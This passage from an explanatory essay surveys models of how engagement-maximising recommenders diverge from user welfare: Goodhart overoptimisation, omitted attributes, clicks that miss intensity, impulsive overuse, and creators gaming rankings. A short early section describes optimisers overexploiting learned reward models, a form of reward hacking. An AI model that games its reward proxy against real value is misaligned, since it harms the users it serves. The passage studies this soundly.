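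In a small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the designers of a recommender misjudge how easily a user's taste will drift towards what the user has already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' test score correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the best test score achieved a real satisfaction of only 986, while the best available algorithm reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that an example this simple is not compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a score can correlate strongly with satisfaction across all algorithms even when the top-scoring algorithm satisfies the user far less than the best alternative.

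Learned scoring models provide better evidence of a rise and fall. Gao and colleagues trained models to predict the preferences of a larger model, which stood in for human judges, and then searched for text that the predictions rated highly. The larger model's score for that text rose at first and later fell, which normally distributed errors that are independent of value can't explain. More training data reduced the problem, while models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Kwa and colleagues later tested two such models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors depend on value. These models rate chatbot answers, but a platform that ranks by predicted clicks or survey answers is also optimising the output of a learned model.

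None of these papers measures the errors on a real feed. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can show that the errors meet the favourable conditions. For recommenders, nobody has shown that the errors meet either the favourable or the unfavourable conditions.

### When the score leaves something out

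In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a different fault, a score that omits some of the things people care about. Their example is a recommender whose total utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent limited user attention and screen space, they cap the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. The recommender's designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the score because they find diversity and well-being hard to measure.

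A feed that starts in chronological order might develop like this. (The starting numbers are invented.)

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first, the recommender slightly reduces diversity and well-being while greatly increasing revenue and engagement quality, and total utility rises. Later, further losses in diversity and well-being bring very little gain, and users end up worse off than under the chronological feed.

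Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much more drastic result, that optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes total utility below any level you care to name. It rests on several assumptions:

- All the attributes compete for the same limited resources.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction ends in a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the score can fall very far.
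- The score never changes, and the optimiser keeps going until the score is as high as it can get.

They present the four-attribute example as meeting these conditions, but it shows overoptimisation, not unlimited harm. Because the sum of squares is limited, no attribute can fall below −10, and full optimisation leaves the omitted attributes at 0. Total utility therefore ends at 10 or more whichever attributes the score includes.

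Real recommenders may fail to meet most of these assumptions. Attributes compete to some extent because attention is limited, but better predictions of what someone likes can raise engagement and satisfaction together. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* similarly objected that the model excludes improvements that benefit everything at once. The assumption about how far an attribute can fall is also doubtful for an individual user, who can close the app. It is more plausible for harms that continue after the app is closed, such as damage to a community. If people use the app less as it gets worse, long-run engagement will reflect some of what the score seems to leave out.

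Companies do revise the score, as X has done by changing its weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revisions can reverse their result, as long as the optimiser moves slowly between revisions and wastes nothing. The designers should include whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the example, a small increase in revenue adds seven times as much utility per unit of resources as a small increase in diversity, so a score based on revenue and engagement quality does no harm. Once all four attributes reach 5, increasing any of them is equally worthwhile, and the designers should stop optimising. But this method requires them to notice how much diversity and well-being have fallen, and both are hard for them to measure.

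### When a click does not record how much

Engagement can also mislead when clicks accurately reflect what users like, because they don't measure how much users like it. A click on a post that someone faintly likes counts the same as a click on one they will remember for years. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) isolates this problem with a model in which users always choose what is best for them, never on impulse, and no creator designs items to game the metric.

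In each period the platform shows a user two new items, and the user picks one of them or takes the outside option of doing something else. Items are either *popular*, with the same basic value for everyone, or *niche*, with a basic value that varies widely between users. A fraction p of users are fans, who value niche items at (1 − p)/p, and everyone else values them at −1. If 10% of users are fans, for example, each fan values niche items at 9. For any p, the average value of a niche item across all users is zero, the same as the outside option.

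The user's utility from an option is its basic value plus a random term that averages zero, since a person's mood and the particular item also matter. The user takes the option with the highest utility. If the two items have basic values a and b, and the random terms follow the Gumbel distribution that is standard in models of choice, then

probability of engagement = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

expected utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

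The 1 in each formula stands for the outside option. Engagement can never exceed 1 per period, but utility has no such limit.

The Always Popular Policy (APP) shows two popular items every time. If popular items have a value of 1, engagement is 2e/(1 + 2e), or about 0.845 per period, and expected utility is ln(1 + 2e), or about 1.86. Expected utility would be zero with no recommendations, so APP is far better for users than nothing. The next table shows what happens if the platform replaces one popular item with a niche one, when 10% of users are fans.

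| Items shown | Fans: engagement | Fans: utility | Others: engagement | Others: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 0.845 | 1.86 | 0.845 | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 0.9999 | 9.00 | 0.755 | 1.41 |

When the niche item is included, fans become nearly five times as well off, but their engagement rises by less than a fifth because they were already choosing something in most periods. Average utility across all users rises from 1.86 to 2.17, while average engagement falls from 0.845 to 0.780. A platform that looks only at this period's engagement will therefore leave the item out.

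As a score for value, engagement here greatly underrates the best items. This is the opposite of a heavy-tailed error that overrates bad ones. The favourable result for heavy-tailed value does not apply because it requires a score that rises with value, and a count of choices hardly rises once someone is almost certain to choose the item.

### What exploring costs and who gains

A platform can't tell in advance which users are fans, and under APP the platform never learns this. Besbes and colleagues therefore propose PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations), which starts by showing one popular and one niche item and updates the probability that the user is a fan after each choice. If that probability drops below its starting value, p, PEAR switches permanently to two popular items. Users who aren't fans pass over the niche item about 91% of the time, so for most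 of them the experiment ends after one period.

The size of this loss depends on the *discount factor*, the weight a platform gives to each period relative to the one before. With a factor of 0 only the present counts, while at 0.99 the future counts about 100 times as much as the present period. Besbes and colleagues calculate the first two rows below for popular items with a value of 1, as p approaches zero. The last row follows from their formulas.

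| Discount factor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in engagement, PEAR compared with APP | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| Change in utility, PEAR compared with APP | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |
| Share of fans above which exploring also raises engagement | none | 5.9% | 0.63% | 0.063% |

With PEAR, users gain 53.4% in utility and the platform loses 0.12% of its engagement at a discount factor of 0.99. If the platform is fully short-sighted, users gain 29.3% and the platform loses 10.6%. PEAR comes close to the best possible utility when fans are very rare and the platform is very patient, so under those conditions the gain is nearly the whole welfare gap, although PEAR is not exactly the aligned recommender. The gap shrinks if popular items are better. When popular items have a value of 3 instead of 1, users' gain on a very patient platform drops from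 54% to 27%.

These averages hide a very uneven result. Suppose that 0.5% of users are fans, so that each values niche items at 199. Out of 1,000 users, five see their utility rise from 1.86 per period to about 199. The other 995 lose about 0.3% of their total utility to an experiment that doesn't benefit them. Summed across all users, utility is clearly higher under PEAR, but a welfare measure based on the typical user would favour APP, the engagement maximiser.

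The conflict with engagement also covers a narrower range than the headline figures suggest. Besbes and colleagues prove that for any discount factor and any popular value, there is a threshold p₀ such that never showing niche items maximises engagement when the share of fans is at or below p₀. They don't calculate p₀ or prove anything about larger shares.

Their formulas do put a ceiling on it. At a discount factor of 0.99, trying niche items on someone who dislikes them costs about 0.098 units of engagement in total. Finding a fan gains 0.155 units in every period, or about 15.5 over the discounted future. Exploring therefore increases engagement when

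15.5 × p > 0.098 × (1 − p)

which is true if more than about 0.63% of users are fans. If 1% are, PEAR raises average utility by roughly 52% and engagement goes up slightly too. Never showing niche items can only be the engagement-maximising policy if fewer than about one user in 160 is a fan, and such fans would have to value niche items at more than 150 when popular ones are worth 1.

An engagement maximiser that plans far ahead would usually explore because doing so raises later engagement, and much of the loss in this model comes from short-sightedness. A platform with a discount factor of 0, which counts only immediate engagement, never gains engagement from showing a niche item, however many fans it has, at least when popular items have a value of 1. Ranking each item by the average user's predicted engagement produces the same behaviour, which is why Besbes and colleagues liken APP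 to the ranking methods platforms typically use.

### Tastes that vary by degree

Dividing users into fans and everyone else is a strong simplification, and PEAR also requires knowing p and the value of popular items. Besbes and colleagues relax both assumptions in numerical experiments. They draw each user's value for niche items from a generalised Pareto distribution, so users can like these items to any degree. The lowest value is still −1 and the average is still zero. The parameter ξ controls how unequal tastes are. About 37% of users prefer niche items to the outside option at ξ = 0, 25% at ξ = 0.5, and 8% at ξ = 0.9.

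The exploring policy is DICE (Diverse-then-Customized). It shows one item of each type for a fixed number of periods, counts the user's choices, and then shows only the type chosen more often. It needs no information about how values are distributed and, like PEAR, never measures utility.

Ranking APP and DICE by engagement gives a different order from ranking them by utility only when ξ is large, which means that few people like niche items but some like them very much. In that case, APP gets more engagement but DICE gives users more utility. With a discount factor of 0.999, the difference in engagement is tiny and the gain in utility is substantial, as in the simpler model. But Besbes and colleagues compare only these two policies, and they don't show that APP maximises engagement when tastes follow a Pareto distribution. They also leave out platforms with many kinds of niche item, where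 each further niche means another trial that most users won't enjoy.

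## Users who watch more than they want to

Users in the model by Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar always choose what is best for them, but many real people say they don't. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use, such as television or social media, 76% of the time, a higher rate than for any other temptation.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that learns from the behaviour of users who watch more than they want to. They compare the platform to a well-meaning party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model tries to make users as well off as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay.

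### Two decision-makers in one user

The model splits each user in two. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. *System 2* thinks ahead, and it decides whether to open the app in the first place. Welfare means system 2's utility, and engagement means session length, counted in items. Four numbers describe the situation:

- The *value* v is what an average item is worth to system 2 while it is still interested.
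- The *span* q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- The *moreishness* p is the probability that an item pulls the user on to the next one by impulse.
- The *opportunity cost* W is what system 2 would have gained by doing something else for the length of one item.

If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

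A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, system 2 gets nothing more from the content, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The chance of watching one unwanted item is p, the chance of watching a second is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. Each of them costs W. Therefore

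expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Users deciding with System 2 know roughly what a visit will bring, including any overrun. If they expect negative utility, they stay away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1, so that system 2 wants two items per session on average.

| Moreishness p | Expected session length | Expected utility |
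|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its feed more moreish, sessions triple in length while utility falls from 4 to 0. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that a platform able to change only p always maximises session length where the user's utility is zero.

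Zero welfare here means the user is as well off as without the platform. In this model, the engagement maximiser never leaves the user worse off than that, because system 2 foresees the overrun and can refuse to start watching. The welfare gap is still as large as it could be, since the aligned recommender would have given the user 4.

The formulas also imply that a user quits when unwanted items make up more than 1 − W/v of the average session, which is two-thirds in this example. If items were worth 10 instead of 3, the limit would be nine-tenths. An engagement maximiser with better content can therefore waste a larger share of people's viewing time before they quit.

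### Why session data cannot settle it

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If nothing in the feed is moreish and the platform raises q from 0.5 to 5/6, the average session again grows from 2 items to 6, but this time utility rises from 4 to 12.

More detailed records of session length would not help the platform distinguish these cases, because the full distribution of session lengths, like the formulas, is symmetric in p and q. For example, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 and a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 both average 6 items and produce the same proportions of short, medium and long sessions. With v = 3 and W = 1, users get a utility of 9 from the first feed, which has the larger span, and 0 from the second, which is more moreish.

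Session length also carries no information about v, as long as people keep coming back. If every item became twice as valuable, users would still stop when they had seen enough, and the average session would not get longer.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that behavioural signals collected in bulk disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. The two-system model doesn't depend on this claim, because even when most viewing is deliberate, the platform can't tell from session lengths which viewing isn't deliberate.

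### Salad and junk food

A real platform has no dial for moreishness. It selects content by features it can observe, such as topic or length, and each selection brings its own combination of p, q and v. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations a *content manifold*. Some manifolds are like salad, where the most appealing options are also good for people, and some are like junk food. (Creators who adapt to the ranking may add moreish options to the set.)

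On many manifolds moreishness and value rise together, because people often enjoy the content that grabs them. Suppose v = 3 + 2p, with q = 0.5 and W = 1 as before. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the average session from 2 items to 3 and increases utility from 4 to 5, so at first maximising engagement also benefits users. Beyond 0.5 utility falls, and it reaches zero at p ≈ 0.88, where sessions average 9.5 items. A platform that checked its metric against users' welfare early on would have found that the two agreed, and could have kept relying on the metric long after utility began to fall.

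Theorem 4.1 of the paper says how the two can part on any manifold. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, and each is strictly better on its own measure, the engagement-maximising content must either

- be more moreish, or
- have a greater span but a lower value.

The second possibility doesn't involve impulse, so a viewer with perfect self-control would lose just as much. Suppose someone wants to learn how to fix a tap. A concise set of videos has v = 3 and q = 0.5, and a padded series has v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, with p = 0 for both. The padded series keeps the viewer for 5 items instead of 2, but the viewer's utility is 2.5 instead of 4.

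The converse of the theorem doesn't hold. More moreish content is sometimes better for users, as the example with v = 3 + 2p shows.

Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which engagement maximisation is nearly harmless. Suppose no available content has a moreishness above a, and the value of all content lies within b of some figure v₀. Then

welfare gap ≤ 2b × L + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where L is the average session length under the aligned recommender. If a and b are both 0.05, v₀ is 3 and L is 2 items, the gap is at most 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, or about 9% of a utility of roughly 4. If some content has a moreishness of 0.5, the guarantee weakens to 3.25, which is not much of a guarantee.

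Both conditions concern quantities that the platform can't observe directly. A service offering recorded lectures of similar quality, for example, might meet them, but a feed that mixes celebrity gossip with science lessons seems very unlikely to.

### What surveys and departures could reveal

A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after a session and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Theorem 5.1 describes what it would find:

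- If q is greater than p, average utility eventually rises with session length. It rises throughout if v is more than 2W.
- If q is less than p, average utility eventually falls. It falls throughout if v is less than 2W.
- If q equals p, average utility rises only if v is more than 2W.

The two feeds with the same session length now look very different. The table uses the formula behind the theorem, again with v = 3 and W = 1.

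| Session length | Average utility, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 | Average utility, q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 15.3 | −2.3 |
| 20 | 35.0 | −12.0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the platform can conclude that its content is valuable but very moreish, and might help people to stop. A steady rise is less conclusive. Users of the feed in the middle column lose 1 unit of utility out of a possible 10 to moreishness, and the platform would see no sign of this in that column.

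The theorem also assumes that all sessions come from users with the same p, q, v and W. On a real platform, the people who stay longest may be those who like it most. Satisfaction could then rise with session length across users even if each person's longest sessions were their worst. Comparing sessions by the same person would reduce this problem, though that person may also want different things on different days.

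A platform can learn something without asking anyone, by counting how many people turn up. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which opportunity costs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, q is 0.5, and v = 1 + 0.7p. Their formulas give these results:

| Moreishness p | Average session of those who come | Share who come | Items per person, including those who stay away | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
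| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 99% | 2.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 92% | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 62% | 2.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 4% | 0.24 | 0.002 |

A platform that measures engagement only from active users' sessions would keep raising p until almost no users were left. A platform that counts total viewing across all potential users would stop near p = 0.4, where average utility is about 94% of its maximum. Both maximise engagement, so much of the harm here comes from measuring it only among the users who stayed.

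### Breaks, autoplay and longer menus

The model also predicts the effects of design changes. A reminder to take a break is like an item with no value and no moreishness that doesn't change system 2's interest in the feed. Mixing content from several sources averages their p, q and v, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a feed starts with v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1, and one item in ten is replaced with a break.

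| Feed | Session length without and with breaks | Utility without and with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Very moreish (p = 0.75) | 5.0 → 4.3 | 1.0 → 1.7 |
| Hardly moreish (p = 0.1) | 2.1 → 2.3 | 3.9 → 3.7 |

Breaks help impulsive viewers a good deal and slightly inconvenience others. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment with 84 people that periodically interrupted short videos with the viewer's live camera image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. The interruptions disrupted mindless viewing and let people stop of their own accord, as the model would predict. Participants were most eager to use the black-screen version, which the researchers had intended as a control.

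Interruptions don't work equally well for everyone. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared a pop-up with visual and vibrating obstacles that gradually grew stronger, in a seven-day trial with 104 users of short-video apps. Responses depended on users' capacity for self-regulation. In the model's terms, p depends on the user as well as the content, so the same feed may be salad for one person and junk food for another.

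Autoplay should raise p, since the next item starts before system 2 can intervene. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) found that turning it off reduced daily watching and session length among 76 American Netflix users. But the participants were split on whether autoplay was worthwhile. It presumably saves some of them trouble, because if it only prolonged unwanted viewing, everyone who understood this would want it off.

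Offering more choices can also both help and harm users. A longer menu is more likely to contain something system 2 wants, but each extra thumbnail is another chance to tempt system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting it, a menu of five will do so 67% of the time. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues find that engagement maximisers tend to show more options than is best for users. There are exceptions, because people who fear being drawn in may become choosier and leave sooner when the menu grows.

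### Users who try to steer the feed

People in the basic model can only stay or leave. Real users also try to train their recommender, for example by refusing to open videos they know they would binge on. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they have to look for this to be worthwhile. (*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) also studies users in conflict with themselves, but is concerned with which items they choose, not how long they stay.)

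In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The recommender maximises engagement given users' habits. If people engage with items in proportion to the reward they get from them, their preferences are consistent, and aligning the recommender with those preferences is the same as maximising engagement.

The difficult case has two kinds of item, one better for the user and the other more engaging. One of Shirali's examples is someone who plays music while working. Calm music would be best, but they are a fan of a singer whose songs are more engaging and more distracting. If they play the singer's songs whenever the recommender offers them, it will keep offering them. If they refuse, they go without those songs for a while but get better suggestions later.

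When other listeners' behaviour pushes the recommender strongly towards the singer, refusing pays only if

user's horizon > reward from calm music / (reward from calm music − reward from the singer)

where the horizon is roughly how many steps ahead the user takes into account. With rewards of 10 and 8, the user must look more than 5 steps ahead. With rewards of 10 and 9.5, it takes more than 20, although less is at stake. A user with a shorter horizon gives in and plays whatever the recommender prefers.

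A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort, because the listener can tell the recommender what they want without refusing every song. Suppose the singer's songs hold the listener for twice as long as calm music, and pressing the button lowers the listener's reward by 1 unit. By Shirali's formula, the required horizon drops from 5 steps to 3.5. X's ranking code already uses a similar signal, subtracting heavily from a post's score when it predicts that the user will mark it "not interested".

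The result assumes a very capable recommender that knows every group's strategy, and users who know exactly what each item is worth to them. It also leaves users to do all the steering of the feed. Those with the least self-control, who have the most to gain from steering it, may well be the least able to plan ahead.

### A recommender that discourages long sessions

The alternative is to change what the recommender maximises, which Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) tested on simulated users in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. Each user estimates an action's worth by combining habit and planning. The parameter β sets the weight on planning, so users with a low β are impulsive. In the simulation, brief social media use has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use, which can have harmful after-effects.

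Their recommender has two modules. The module that promotes use earns +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The module that discourages use earns +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use is prolonged. Their baseline is a system in which both modules promote use. They simulated three kinds of user: those for whom most content is addictive, those for whom some is, and those for whom most isn't. They ran the simulation 200 times for each kind, with 100,000 steps per run.

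Under the engagement-maximising baseline, most users in the first population became addicted, meaning they kept choosing short-term rewards over the best long-term plan. Users who found little of the content addictive gradually left the platform and did well without it. Few users of any kind settled into a balance between social media and healthier activities.

Adding the discouraging module made use more balanced, but over time many people left entirely, which a company would probably not want. Balance became more stable when the promoting module learned more slowly, and improved again when feedback to either module updated both. This "paired" version substantially reduced addiction in every population and also worked with 16 kinds of content instead of 4.

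Livella and colleagues do not say how large these improvements were, and some addiction persisted under difficult conditions. They say the paired system does not sacrifice engagement, but they report no engagement figures. The simulation shows that penalising long sessions can work on users designed to have this weakness. Finding out how many real users have it would require experiments on people.

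### Evidence from people's phones

The best evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% could also set themselves daily time limits, which took effect the next day and were usually hard to override.

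Setting a limit was optional and earned no reward, yet 78% of people with the feature were still using limits that restricted them in the final weeks. The feature reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. Someone whose choices always matched their preferences would have no reason to pay for a tool that blocks those choices, so this is good evidence of a conflict like the one between system 1 and system 2.

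The assumption that system 2 foresees the overrun is also fairly accurate. Participants who had neither limits nor incentives to cut down underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use and paid them for accurate predictions. In the worked example, a user who underestimated their sessions by 4% would keep coming until the average session reached 6.25 items, for a net loss of 0.25. So real users can end up slightly worse off than without the platform, which cannot happen in the model.

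The model leaves out habit, however, which turned out to matter. Allcott and colleagues paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks and was still 19 minutes lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three after that. Combining both results in an economic model, they estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

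As a rough translation, if 31% of the items in the worked example were unwanted, p would be about 0.47 and utility would be 3.1 instead of 4. The user would be worse off, but still far from quitting.

The amount of overuse varies widely between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the total benefit that American users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

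These figures have limits. The participants were not representative of American adults, and reweighting the sample to resemble the country makes the estimated problem larger. The survey walked people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. Short-form video has also grown enormously since 2020. The main limitation for comparing recommenders is that the experiment did not vary how the apps ranked content. Some of the 48 minutes might come from messages, notifications or boredom, and that part would remain under an aligned recommender.

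### Whether the reflective self is right

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences. Their model gives no weight to whatever system 1 enjoys, so Rohin Shah's worry about reflection that removes all the "unvirtuous fun" applies here too.

The results depend on whether items in the unwanted phase give the user real pleasure that system 2 disregards. If each item gives pleasure worth 0.5, the session at p = 0.8 is worth 2 instead of 0. If the pleasure is worth 1, the unwanted items do no net harm, and neither does making the feed more moreish, as long as people keep using it. But system 2 still decides whether to visit, so at any p above 0.8 the user would quit a platform that benefits them.

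People can misjudge their own use when they reflect on it. Research by Anderson and Wood on Instagram users, summarised in Nature Asia (2025), suggests that media talk of social media "addiction" may lead people to overestimate how addicted they are. A user who believes that message might set strict time limits, or say in a survey that they regret an evening spent on social media, even if the evening wasn't a bad one.

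The well-being results in the phone experiment give mixed evidence on whether a large share of viewing is wasted. If it were, cutting it should make people noticeably happier. Paying people to cut down improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and offering them limits improved it by a statistically insignificant 0.04. Participants found it easier to concentrate, but neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. However, participants had reduced their use for at most six weeks before the final survey, and better concentration may itself satisfy their system 2 preferences.

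Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to judge individual features instead of use in general. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds raise session length. The test still relies on what people want in advance, so it doesn't answer the objection, but it at least lets researchers ask about something specific, like autoplay, instead of whether people are addicted.

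## Creators who respond to the ranking rule

In the models so far, the recommender chooses among existing items, but on real platforms people make new items with the ranking in mind. Shen (2025) compared print and online headlines from major US newspapers and found the online ones more slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved towards that of the print ones. According to *Instagram recommendation algorithm*, news outlets raised the share of videos among their posts by 5% after Instagram's recommender began to favour video, though they took a while to adjust.

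Facebook overhauled its feed in 2018 to boost "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti had complained that a post did well because people were arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, but *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) found that political content made up a much larger share of posts after the change, in a sample of pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. This was mainly because the number of non-political posts fell, so some of the response may have come from creators who gave up posting.

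Creators' responses make it harder to choose a ranking metric. Shares might identify the best of today's posts, because the people who made them were not competing for shares. Once a platform ranks posts by shares, creators will add whatever attracts shares with the least effort, and shares will become a worse measure of quality, as Goodhart's law predicts. Tests on existing posts can't detect this effect, and neither can experiments that re-rank a few people's feeds with a browser extension, because these give creators no reason to change what they post.

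### A game between creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model the response as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality q, which users like, and its level of gaming tricks g, such as clickbait or offensive language, which they dislike. In the main example, engagement stands for retweets:

engagement = q + g

user's utility = q − g/t + α

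creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks. The baseline utility α is what an item is worth to the user, compared with the outside option, if its creator makes no effort. The cost of tricks, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks always gain engagement at a lower cost than quality does.

The game has four stages:

1. All creators choose q and g at the same time.
2. A user of a random type arrives.
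3. The platform, which knows the user's type, rules out items that would give this user negative utility. It recommends the item with the highest score among the rest.
4. The user consumes the item if its utility is at least zero, the value of the outside option.

A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends their item and pays the cost either way. Immorlica and colleagues look for an *equilibrium*, where no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy. Creators have to randomise, because a rival who could predict an item's score would make one that scored slightly higher.

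In stage 3, engagement ranking scores each item by q + g, and quality ranking scores it by q alone. Random recommendation gives every acceptable item the same chance of being chosen.

### When all users are alike

Suppose there are two creators, tricks are free, and every user has t = 1 and α = 0.5. The equilibrium formulas in the paper give these averages for the item a user consumes:

| Ranking rule | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's utility |
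|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks that take no effort until users are about to refuse the item. To add more, they have to improve its quality, because users tolerate one more unit of tricks for each extra unit of quality. Users get good items, but the tricks cancel out all the benefit. Random recommendations give creators no reason to add tricks or improve quality, so users get the baseline of 0.5.

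The general theorem covers identical users with any tolerance and any γ from 0 up to 1. If α is positive, user welfare is lower under engagement ranking than under random recommendations. If α is zero or negative, user welfare is zero under both.

The second case applies when effortless items are not worth consuming. With α = −0.5, for example, creators facing random recommendations supply 0.5 units of quality, because users would refuse an item with less and any more would bring no extra exposure. Engagement ranking may produce better items, but creators again add tricks that cancel the benefit to users. User welfare is therefore the same as under random recommendations, and still lower than under quality ranking, which would give users about 0.21.

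Random recommendations do better in the first case only because items made without effort still have some value. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, study creators who can compete only on quality. In their model, users are best off when the platform always shows the best item, and creators make no effort if they all get equal exposure. The theorem therefore doesn't support random recommendations on a platform whose creators have few ways to game the ranking.

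### Better items with more tricks

At equilibrium, items with more tricks also have higher quality, because only a good item can include many tricks without putting users off. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for identical users when tricks take effort to produce. With several types of user, the result holds among items aimed at the same type.

They check the prediction on a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated how angry the author of each tweet seemed. They use anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The two were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Likes are also a form of engagement, so the same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes. The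 data are compatible with the model but are not strong evidence for it.

Surprisingly, the average quality users consume falls as tricks become more expensive. In the example above, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts it from 0.67 to 0.28. No creator will spend more than 1, the most they can earn, and if tricks are free, all of that can go on quality. At γ = 0.5, the most elaborate item has 0.5 units of quality and 1 unit of tricks, and the tricks account for half its cost. When users are identical, quality ranking leads to higher average quality than engagement ranking unless tricks are free, in which case the two are equal. When users differ, engagement ranking can fall far behind even if tricks are free. With ten types of user, for example, average quality is in some cases at most 0.1 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking.

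Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their metrics, as Twitter has done, because creators would no longer spend effort working out how to game them. But higher quality would not necessarily make users better off. When γ rises from 0 to 0.5, users' utility rises slightly, from 0 to 0.01, even though quality falls by more than half. The paper's formulas imply that with identical users, making tricks harder never reduces welfare under engagement ranking. The gain in quality is therefore a poor reason to make gaming easier if the aim is to benefit users.

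### When users differ

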